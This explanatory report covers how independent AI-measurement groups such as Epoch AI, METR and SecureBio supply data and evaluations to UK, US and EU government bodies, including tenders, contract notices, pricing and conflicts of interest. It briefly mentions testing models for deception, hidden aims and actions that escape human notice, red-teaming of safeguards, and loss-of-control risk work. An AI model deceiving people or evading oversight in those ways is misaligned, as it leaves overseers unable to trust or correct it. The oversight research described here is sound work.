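# How independent AI-measurement groups inform governments

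## Who measures AI, which government bodies ask, and why they look outside

In 2024 and 2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on artificial intelligence, consulted for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In 2026 it did similar work for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Epoch AI lists both engagements on its *Funders* web page, which covers its larger donors and clients, alongside work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, a hedge fund and an electricity research institute.

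Epoch AI is a measurement group, an organisation outside government and the AI developers that tests AI systems or collects data on AI development. Governments rely on such groups because the facts they need for AI policy (how capable the strongest models are, how much computing went into them, how many companies could build another) are mostly held by a few private firms. Governments use these groups' figures to make decisions, so whoever selects the figures has some influence over the outcome. Epoch AI's answer to this problem is that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations, though it "might point out the consequences of a policy", such as the number of developers that a given rule would cover. Whether technical analysis can inform policy without becoming advocacy depends partly on which government bodies ask which groups, and on what each side cannot do for itself.

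### What measurement groups do

Some groups mainly compile statistics on AI. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Epoch AI now keeps databases of AI chips, chip clusters, data centres, investment and training compute. Stanford University publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, and the AI Index team and Epoch AI jointly studied what AI development costs.

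Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. Governments are interested in training compute because more compute has tended to go with more capable models, and because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. But it is a rough guide. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, described compute as one way to pick out the systems worth testing, but conceded that the method "could miss other systems that may pose risk".

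Other groups test the models themselves. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is one kind of evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. One example is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with OpenAI. UK AISI also uses methods with no fixed question list. For example, its experts try to get a model to help with a crime. In "uplift" studies, its researchers compare people who have help from an AI system with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

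METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the best-known tester of AI autonomy. For most of its history, the nonprofit has measured what AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) can do, from small code edits to whole research projects. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would catch them. Apollo Research, in London, tests models for deception and hidden aims. SecureBio focuses on biology, especially whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In much of its testing, FAR.AI tries to break the safeguards that developers put on their models.

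Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models on quality, speed and price. Its readers are mostly people deciding which model to buy. A ministry can use the same tables, but the company did not design them to answer a ministry's questions.

The kinds of work overlap. Epoch AI, for example, also runs evaluations, and in 2025 it worked with METR on a software engineering benchmark. From a government's point of view, they differ most in how much they depend on the developers. Counting data centres requires little cooperation from the companies that own them, while testing an unreleased model requires the developer to provide it. METR, for instance, accepts no funding from AI companies but uses significant amounts of free model access that they provide.

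### How it began: the 2023 Taskforce

In April 2023 the British prime minister and technology secretary announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. The government called the Taskforce the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. It had a newly recruited research team but no basis in law. That year the prime minister also announced a promise that the leading AI companies would give it priority access to their systems. In November 2023 the government made the research team permanent as the AI Safety Institute and left the Taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services, with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

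The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set terms that still shape the field. The institute "is not a regulator" and would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. It would run its own evaluations and work with outside organisations, aiming to complement private evaluators rather than compete with them. The department wanted more testers of every kind because, it said, most evaluations of the most advanced systems were taking place inside the companies that made them, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

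### The government bodies now

DSIT, Epoch AI's client in 2024/25, is being broken up. In July 2026, a new government under Andy Burnham redistributed its functions, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. Science went to a renamed business department, much of digital policy to the culture department, and AI strategy and UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places UK AISI in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance. That taskforce works on growth and public services and shares only its name with the 2023 taskforce. A measurement group that advised DSIT two years ago would now have to look for its readers in several departments.

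UK AISI has come out of the upheaval with more money. Before the move, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to large public computing facilities. By the summer of 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute.

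UK AISI's powers have not grown to match. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Companies can withdraw the access they grant, but so far their goodwill has given UK AISI valuable access. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

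The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a reform that NIST (2025) announced that June, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Like its counterpart, it works by consent. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assess foreign systems.

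It does so on only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. UK AISI's annual funding of £66 million is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, so the comparison seems to leave out the extra £120 million. The centre may have worse problems than its budget. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, and it has stopped publishing its test results. NIST still publishes the centre's guidance, including a draft on how to measure uplift that is open for comment until February 2027. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that three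 of the centre's senior officials are to move to the White House.

On paper, the EU AI Office is by far the strongest of the three. The EU AI Act lets the Commission, working through the Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. In some circumstances, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. Besides turning to Epoch AI, the Office has a technical assistance contract with METR on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

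These bodies meet in an international network, founded in November 2024, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped "safety" from their names within ten months. The network says its new name reflects its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its members now describe their work in almost the same terms as the measurement groups do, which makes the groups natural suppliers to them and, up to a point, rivals.

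### Why governments go outside

The usual reason for hiring outsiders is that few people can test a frontier model well, and companies pay them more than governments do. This reason is probably weaker than it sounds for the UK, since UK AISI has recruited strongly despite paying less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge. It is much stronger for a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it also applies to ordinary departments that write rules on AI, energy or exports but have no testers of their own. Specialists are also not interchangeable, so even a hundred people who are good at attacking safeguards would not make a team that can estimate how many chips a country has.

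Governments also look outside for speed. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that even a deep investigation with expert attackers takes several weeks. Building or moving a government unit takes far longer. When the Lords debated the end of DSIT, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko, who was worried about UK AISI losing momentum, said that any such reorganisation would take a year. He added that "12 months is an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. A group that already exists can start testing without that delay.

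Access to existing data may be the best reason for governments to look outside, though it gets less attention than the other two. Even a ministry that can hire a tester next month cannot go back and start recording in 2021. Epoch AI gives the example of estimating how many developers a rule based on training compute would cover. That requires compute estimates for many models, made by one consistent method over several years. Very few organisations have these, and buying a few weeks of Epoch AI's time costs a government much less than rebuilding the database would.

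Independence from the developers is harder to assess. UK AISI argues for third-party testing because people with no stake in a model can check its maker's claims and choose for themselves which risks to examine. That is true, but outside groups can have ties to developers too. Epoch AI has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and METR needs the companies' models. Government bodies aren't fully independent either. UK AISI depends on voluntary access, and several of its senior people came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, while NIST describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". Every body close enough to the developers to measure their systems ends up with some obligation to them, and a government has to find out what that obligation is in each case.

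An outside group is also at a distance from ministers, and the American case suggests that this can matter as much. Critics of CAISSI's new reporting line told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others in the same ABC News story thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right. A nonprofit with its own donors can at least publish a figure that a ministry would rather not see, unless it has signed away that right.

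### What a state has to do for itself

There is a serious argument that outside groups cannot replace government testers, and the first reason is secrecy. Testing whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon requires knowing which steps are difficult, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The 2023 founding paper claimed that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". That is an overstatement, since non-government groups such as SecureBio test for dangerous biological knowledge. But outside groups cannot easily check their results against intelligence about real attackers, which is necessary to judge what threat a score represents.

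The second argument for state testers is that only a state can order a company to open its model to inspection or punish it for refusing. But of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office has such powers, so the argument does not yet apply to state testers in general. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in the UK's approach to AI, followed by the independent verification of safety claims. Until Parliament grants those powers, UK AISI can ask a developer for a model on behalf of the government, but it can no more require access than METR can.

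That is still a considerable exception, and it also affects what happens to the results. On 30 November 2026 Burnham warned that AI could outpace human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his warning alongside UK AISI's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. UK AISI is now part of the prime minister's office, where an independent measurement group has to earn a hearing or be invited in.

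In practice governments both measure AI themselves and use outside groups. UK AISI partners with METR and helps fund it, so the British state pays for some of the outside capacity it might otherwise have to build. A ministry loses little by asking an outside group for a count of data centres or a trend in training compute when that group already has the data. Outsiders can supply methods and perhaps some of the tests for classified threats, but the state has to do the rest.

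## Choosing the client, the form of engagement and the price

Governments can get much of what outside groups know for free. Epoch AI publishes its databases online, where officials can use them without asking anyone. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 107 notable mentions of its work in media and reports, including a Federal Reserve note on AI competition and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI. Researchers at the KIRA Center, a German think tank, used Epoch AI's database of chip clusters to compare Germany's computing capacity with the rest of the world's. Philip Fox of the center told Epoch AI that the resulting report informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

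The main advantage of open data is that a ministry can hardly pressure a group over a figure the group published before the ministry wanted it. However, the group seldom learns which decision its figure informed or whether the reader understood it, and officials get answers only to questions the group already thought worth asking. More tailored work brings the group and the ministry closer together, and somebody usually has to pay for it.

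### Briefings and memberships

After free downloads, the simplest form of engagement is a briefing. In 2025 Epoch AI's staff spoke, unpaid, to members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, to congressional staffers and to the British government's AI directorate. Briefings let officials hear an explanation and ask questions without running a procurement. But donors bear the cost, and lobbyists also offer legislators free briefings. A group can keep some distance from lobbying by briefing anyone who asks and showing every party the same charts, but it looks more like a lobbyist if it comes uninvited in the week of a vote.

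A group that gives governments free briefings relies heavily on its reputation. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that people in Washington's policy circles do not see Epoch as having "motivated reasoning". Epoch chose that remark for its own annual review, so it is weak evidence of what those circles think. But it does describe the reputation a group could lose if its free briefings start to look like campaigning.

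Memberships and research partnerships last longer but commit both sides to less. Besides its partnership with UK AISI, METR belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and to the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brings together outside organisations to work with the American testing centre. Such arrangements often have no fixed deliverable. The group learns early what worries officials and can influence draft methods, and the government gets expertise without a contract. However, the group has to commit staff time, and its name may add credibility to conclusions it had little part in.

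The distinction between paid and unpaid work is also unclear. METR counts UK AISI as a funder, alongside foundations and individual donors, but lists its EU contract separately, as a small part of its income. A funder usually supports a group's own programme, while a client pays for work it has specified. Readers of METR's findings on either government's policies would want to know whether that government is a funder or a client.

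### Paid advice and commissioned studies

In a consultation, the client pays for experts' time. Besides its government clients, Epoch AI advised the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates in 2025. According to its *Work with our experts*, clients can also pay a retainer for standing access to its staff, with a 24-hour turnaround on queries. Epoch AI names the EU AI Office among the current and former clients of this service.

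In twenty-four hours, a group can look up an existing estimate, explain it and warn how far off it might be, but it can rarely build a new estimate and have a colleague check it. If the answer goes to a single official, nobody outside will catch a mistake either. A retainer therefore suits a regulator that needs to understand a model released yesterday much better than one that is about to write a number into law.

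Commissioned studies are slower and easier to check. In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, commissioned Epoch AI to study successive generations of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Epoch AI delivered a "data insight", its term for a short investigation built around one graph and one main finding. For larger questions, it proposes about three months' work and a detailed written report, similar in scale to the study of AI's power demand it did with EPRI, the electricity research institute.

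Anyone can check and reuse a published study, but the client has to choose the question months before seeing an answer, and a new model may change what the client needs to know in the meantime. A government that wants tests built for it, as well as a report, has to commit for even longer and usually has to hold a competition for the work.

### The EU AI Office's tender

The largest tender so far for measurement groups in Europe came out of the EU AI Act. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate models and ask developers to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. In 2025 the Commission invited outside organisations to bid to help it enforce the Act, under the title "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). The tender was initially valued at €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. By July 2025, the Commission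 had raised the estimate to €9,330,000 in a call for bids due by 25 August.

The Commission split the tender into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. Five cover one kind of risk each, and the sixth covers software for running tests. The winners are a mix of AI safety nonprofits and ordinary consultancies. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists who will work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the Commission awarded contracts on loss of control to METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) records that the sociotechnical work, on harms to society at large, went to a consultancy and its partners. Woollacott's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and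 cyber risk assessment* (2026) names the firms that will study cyberattacks.

| Lot | Value when first announced | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI |
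| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead unclear; FAR.AI does red-teaming as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The reports on cyber offence, loss of control and sociotechnical risks do not give lot numbers, but their subjects match Lots 2, 3 and 5.

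The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* lists the same tasks for all five risk lots. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could lead to serious harm. The workshops produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds that guide later testing. The contractors then build new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public evaluations into the same framework. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template. On request, they carry out more complex work such as red-teaming (attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses) and uplift studies. They also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

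The order of the tasks matters because the workshop determines what the tests should measure. Suppose a workshop considers an amateur who wants to grow a dangerous virus, and decides that the hardest step is working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The contractors would then need a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a score above which the Office should worry. If the workshop picked the wrong step, even a good test would measure something irrelevant. Keeping the new tests private also helps, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

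Of all the work in the tender, setting the thresholds brings contractors closest to making policy. Measurements can establish how often a model gives correct advice, but somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. The Commission wants contractors to produce the thresholds together with the AI Office, so they share in that decision while officials keep the legal responsibility. A careful contractor would set out several possible thresholds, explain what each would mean, and leave the choice to the Office.

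On Lot 1, FAR.AI leads the consortium and contributes experience in AI safety research and red-teaming. SaferAI, a Paris-based nonprofit, works on governance and risk modelling. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, helps with threat modelling. Nemesys Insights contributes knowledge of CBRN threats, and EquiStamp does the engineering for the evaluations. The consortium is to deliver threat models, benchmarks for the chosen scenarios and assessments of frontier models over three years.

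SecureBio (2026) describes its own share of the work in more detail. It will supply ready-made biological evaluations, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for scenarios that existing tests miss. It will also do quality assurance and "human baselining", in which experts take the same tests so that their scores can be compared with a model's. Finally, it will handle the infrastructure for running the evaluations consistently across models.

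€1.8 million is little money for this much work. Split evenly over three years and six organisations, it comes to €100,000 per organisation per year. The real split is surely uneven, but no split would pay for six new teams. The consortium probably has to rely heavily on its members' existing tests and staff, which other funders have paid for. This gives the Commission a good price and favours bidders who already have tests over those who would start from scratch.

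### Reading the British award notices

British contracts on AI risk tend to be smaller and more numerous than the EU's, though one is bigger than any of the six lots in the EU tender. In July 2025 DSIT hired Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a research nonprofit, to support UK AISI's work on models' cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) puts the contract's value at £5 million before VAT, more than half that of the entire EU tender.

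DSIT held a competition for this contract, although the procedure heading on the notice, which is a standard form, reads "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition". DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized enterprises. It used a dynamic purchasing system, a list of registered suppliers from which a department can invite bids without advertising to everyone. Only suppliers on the list could bid, and a measurement group that has not registered may never hear of such a contract.

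DSIT gave quality 70 points out of 100, price 20, and "social value" (wider benefits to society, such as jobs or training) 10. The notice contains no formula for the price score. Under one common formula, the cheapest bidder gets all 20 points and a bidder who charges twice as much gets 10. The more expensive bidder could make up those 10 points by scoring about 14 percentage points higher on quality (10/70). With these weights, a specialist can charge a good deal more than its rivals and still win, as long as the assessors can recognise better work.

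DSIT initially valued the contract at £2.5 million, half the final figure, and the notice doesn't explain the increase. DSIT may have had a good reason, such as more work or a longer term, but an outsider cannot tell from the notice whether the extra money bought more research.

The same kind of list can also make procurement quick. For a study of the risks of putting advanced AI into critical national infrastructure, DSIT set a closing date of 5 December 2025 and chose RAND Europe, a policy research institute, two weeks later. Work began on 5 January, and the six-month contract is worth £348,959 (DSIT, 2026). In the EU, by comparison, more than four months passed between the August deadline for bids and Technopolis Group's first meeting with its client in January 2026.

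Sometimes DSIT awards a contract without a competition. In October 2025 it awarded SaferAI £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's methods of assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the notice for the award, records one bid and gives only "absence of competition for technical reason" as an explanation. DSIT weighted quality and price at 100 each, though weights make no difference when there is only one bidder. It also lists itself as the body that hears complaints about the award, whereas the July notice lists the High Court.

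There is a reasonable case for awarding a contract of this size directly. Few organisations specialise in AI risk assessment, and DSIT may have known all of them. If 18 organisations each spend a week bidding for a £63,000 contract, the bidding probably wastes more effort than the contract justifies. A direct award also saves time and lets an official approach the one person who knows the subject, instead of relying on them to notice an advertisement.

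The loss is greater here than for most contracts, because SaferAI was reviewing part of the department that chose it. SaferAI may well have been the best choice, and may have been harsh. But without rival bids, nobody can compare its price or proposed method with another's, and readers have to trust DSIT that no tougher reviewer was available. DSIT could have added a few sentences on who else it considered with almost no effort.

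DSIT explained its choice of supplier when it announced in April 2025 that it would give Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to deliver the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by experts from many countries. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) argued that ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio as the report's chair, that the writers had to answer to him, and that employing them through his institute was the way to ensure this. DSIT also confirmed that it had carried out a conflict-of-interest assessment. It published this eight days before the earliest date for signing the contract, so a rival had at least some time to object.

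DSIT's argument that the link between chair and writers "cannot be achieved through a different organisation" is open to challenge, because another employer could presumably have written Bengio's authority into its contracts. In effect, ministers decided who would get the money when they chose the chair, and they held no competition at that point. Readers can see this and disagree with it because DSIT set out its reasoning, whereas the SaferAI notice contains no reasoning to assess.

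American awards can be even harder to examine from outside. SecureBio describes its work for the EU as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US testing centre. It does not give the American contract's value or terms. Disclosing a contract's price would rarely help a terrorist, although some secrecy makes sense for tests related to biological weapons.

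### How a group picks clients and sets a price

Epoch AI publishes six questions that it asks about a possible partner. It asks whether the partner will be making important decisions that affect the course of AI, whether the project will deepen Epoch AI's own understanding of AI, and whether the work will be made public. It also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over whatever it can publish, whether it can learn from the partner, and whether it is getting a good deal.

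The EU AI Office does very well on the first question, because few clients can restrict a model across a continent. It probably also does well on learning, because a regulator knows which facts it lacks to make a decision. Public release is more doubtful, because the tender includes tools that only the Commission may use. Epoch AI treats confidential government work on sensitive topics as an exception and looks for a compromise. An investment firm might pay more and argue less, but most investors have far less influence on how AI develops. ARIA's study of GPUs was small and public, and the agency helps decide where British research money goes.

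Epoch AI does not publish weights for the six questions, so a strong answer to one can presumably make up for a weak answer to another. That is sensible for a small organisation, but it leaves room for rationalising, because almost any well-paid project teaches a group something. Work for a client with no decision to make and no wish to publish should be hard to justify at any price, and a group could usefully say so in advance.

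Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid inadvertently subsidising its partners. It spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. The rule clearly makes sense when the client is a hedge fund, since donors did not give money to make investors' research cheaper.

Epoch AI's published figures give a rough idea of what its work costs. It spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, or about $240,000 per person, so a study that took two people three months would cost about $120,000 before any profit. The per-person figure is an average that includes office costs and outside contractors, and a study with satellite images or expensive model runs would cost more. If Epoch AI charged a client $60,000 for the two-person study, its donors would in effect pay the other half.

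For governments the rule is more debatable. A donor who wants better-informed policy might gladly pay half of a ministry's bill. Consultants' rates may also be too high for the public bodies that most need a group's help, such as a small country's regulator or the American centre with its $10 million a year. But a ministry that has paid for an answer is more likely to have a use for it, and a group that charges officials little may come to rely on them for access or prestige instead of money. Epoch AI's free briefings and open data reduce the problem, because a poor client can still learn a lot from them without commissioning anything.

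A group has less freedom over price in a tender. The Commission published its estimate for the EU work, and bidders had to plan around it. Under such a limit, a group that charges consultants' rates has to promise fewer days of work, reuse tests it has already built, or decline to bid.

### The official's choice

Officials must also decide whom to hire, if anyone. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, distinguishes four ways to get an evaluation built. A government can develop it alone, work with a contractor, give a grant to a third party, or leave the job to an AI company. The paper proposes nine criteria for choosing between developers, and uses them first to identify who is capable of the work and then to decide who among those is suitable. It considers difficulties such as the skills and information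 an evaluation requires, and the conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model.

Suppose the EU AI Office wants to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Office may lack the expertise to run the test itself. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but a security engineer cannot easily judge whether a model's advice about growing a virus is right. SecureBio has the expertise to judge this. A leading AI company could probably hire the biologists it needs, and it knows its own model better than anyone.

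The second step rules out the company. The Office would use the test to decide whether developers are meeting their legal duties, and no developer should write the test that it has to pass. That leaves a contract or a grant. A grant would give SecureBio more freedom to follow its own judgement, and might well produce better science. But the Office would have less say over the schedule and the scenarios, and a grant recipient would normally want to publish, after which developers could train on the questions. A contract is better when the client needs a private test by a certain date, and the Office chose one.

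The sorting is less clear for cyberattacks. The Office's staff are strongest in this field, yet it put cyber offence into the most valuable lot. Forty people, however well qualified, may be too few to supervise every developer and also write all the tests. If so, the paper's first step should account for the staff's time as well as their knowledge. The Office may also get more from contractors in a field it understands, because its staff can tell when the work is poor.

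Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accreditation, so that officials don't have to assess every supplier from scratch. The AI Office is working on something similar for the external evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models. In July 2026, it presented a proposal for scoring these evaluators at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says that evaluators should have the right expertise and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A measurement group that works for both regulators and developers will have to watch how its contracts with one affect its standing with the other.

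A scoring system can't settle how officials should treat an expert's personal convictions. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, said on a podcast that she was "an expert telling you, you should freak out". The Irish Times quoted the remark when it reported the Commission's contract. People who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to spend years learning how to measure it, so an official who ruled them out would have few experts left. Officials would do better to hire them for work that others can check, and to have someone less worried do some of the checking.

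### How engagements go wrong

If a client starts with only a vague question, the supplier ends up choosing which risks to study and what to compare them with. The supplier can then influence policy without meaning to, even if it recommends nothing. DSIT's notice for the Rethink Priorities contract, for example, describes research to "support key decision-makers regarding AI security risks", along with the impacts of those risks and possible remedies, but doesn't identify a decision the research should inform. DSIT may have given the bidders a tighter specification, and a research partner for a fast-moving institute does need some latitude.

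Groups usually fix a vague question by rewriting it until it names a quantity, a date and a decision. For example, "How much electricity will AI need?" could become "How many megawatts will the data centres now under construction in this region draw by the end of 2028, and is that more than the planned grid connection can supply?" The group can answer the second question with a margin of error, and a minister can act on the answer. The group can draft the new question, but the official should confirm it in writing, since the official knows what the decision is.

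Other projects fail because the answer comes too late. In August 2026 the Commission used its enforcement powers under the AI Act for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that the demand came only weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI labs. The consortium for cyber risks became publicly known in November, when Capgemini (2026) announced its selection, more than 14 months after the deadline for bids. The firms may have started before the announcement, and the Office had its own security experts to draft the August requests. Still, the contractors for cyber risks, the most topical of the six lots, seem to have been among the last to join.

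Groups can avoid delivering results too late by asking when the decision is due before they agree on a method. If a ministry has to decide in six weeks, a three-month study will come too late, and an existing estimate with an honest uncertainty range would serve it better. The full study can follow if the ministry expects to revisit the decision. The EU contracts partly allow for this by including regular briefings and on-demand evaluations as well as tools that take longer to build.

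Dependence on one client takes longer to notice. METR's EU contract brings in only a small part of its income, so it could lose the contract and carry on. Epoch AI counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, spread across governments, AI companies and investors. A group that hired a dozen people to deliver a single £5 million contract would find it harder to report unwelcome results. It could also lose its client through no fault of its own, as may happen to DSIT's suppliers now that the government is breaking up the department.

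Governments can become dependent in the same way. FAR.AI and EquiStamp each work on two of the EU's lots, and both are on Lot 1. SaferAI models CBRN risks for the EU AI Office, and DSIT chose it to review how UK AISI assesses risk. Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI before winning the contract to develop tests of sociotechnical risk. Such experience is a good reason to hire a supplier again. But if a few suppliers share a mistaken idea of how an attack would unfold, the UK and the EU could both build it into their tests, and each might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

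## Checking funding and personal ties before the work starts

An official who learns of a supplier's ties before signing can still act on them, for instance by hiring a second group or keeping one person off the project. Once the result is out, the same facts mainly help whoever dislikes it. A department can do much of the check from public pages, and so can a reader of the finished study. It comes down to five questions:

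1. Who funds the group, and what share comes from the largest donor?
2. Which AI developers pay it, or give it models and information it could not get elsewhere?
3. What does it own, including shares?
4. Where did the people on this project work before, where have former staff gone, and is anyone discussing a job with a company that the result affects?
5. What does the group disclose without anyone having to ask?

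METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a good test of how much a potential conflict matters. Staff are to write it down in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the field, quotes the passage.

The result of that test depends on the study's subject. Owning shares in chip makers matters a good deal if a ministry is asking about the effects of chip export controls, but hardly at all if it wants a count of the biology models released last year. So it helps to first list the companies that would gain or lose from each possible finding, and then look for ties to them.

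### Epoch AI's public list

Epoch AI is a good group to practise on because it publishes the date of each donation of $70,000 or more, and nearly always the amount. As of December 2026, the stated amounts since 2022 add up as follows.

| Donor | Stated gifts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival & Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
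| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | $50,056,707 | |

Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, made its latest grant, $22.7 million, in October 2026. That grant makes up 45% of the total and is more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. The concentration predates the October gifts, since Coefficient Giving's share would still be about 93% without them.

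Epoch AI's list leaves out smaller gifts, the size of a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and the amounts its clients paid, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000 altogether. These gaps hardly affect the answer to the first question, because it would take $3.1 million of unlisted income to bring Coefficient Giving's share below 90%, and $45.6 million to bring it below half. They matter much more for the second question, because the list doesn't show whether a developer's fee was negligible or a tenth of a year's budget.

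Coefficient Giving supplies 96% of Epoch AI's gifts, so it could probably force the group to close by withdrawing. That is a reason for caution, though not evidence that it has influenced any finding. More than 90% of its money appears to have come as general support, which lets Epoch AI choose its own projects. A subtler worry is that a donor can fund people who already agree with it, and so has no need to give instructions.

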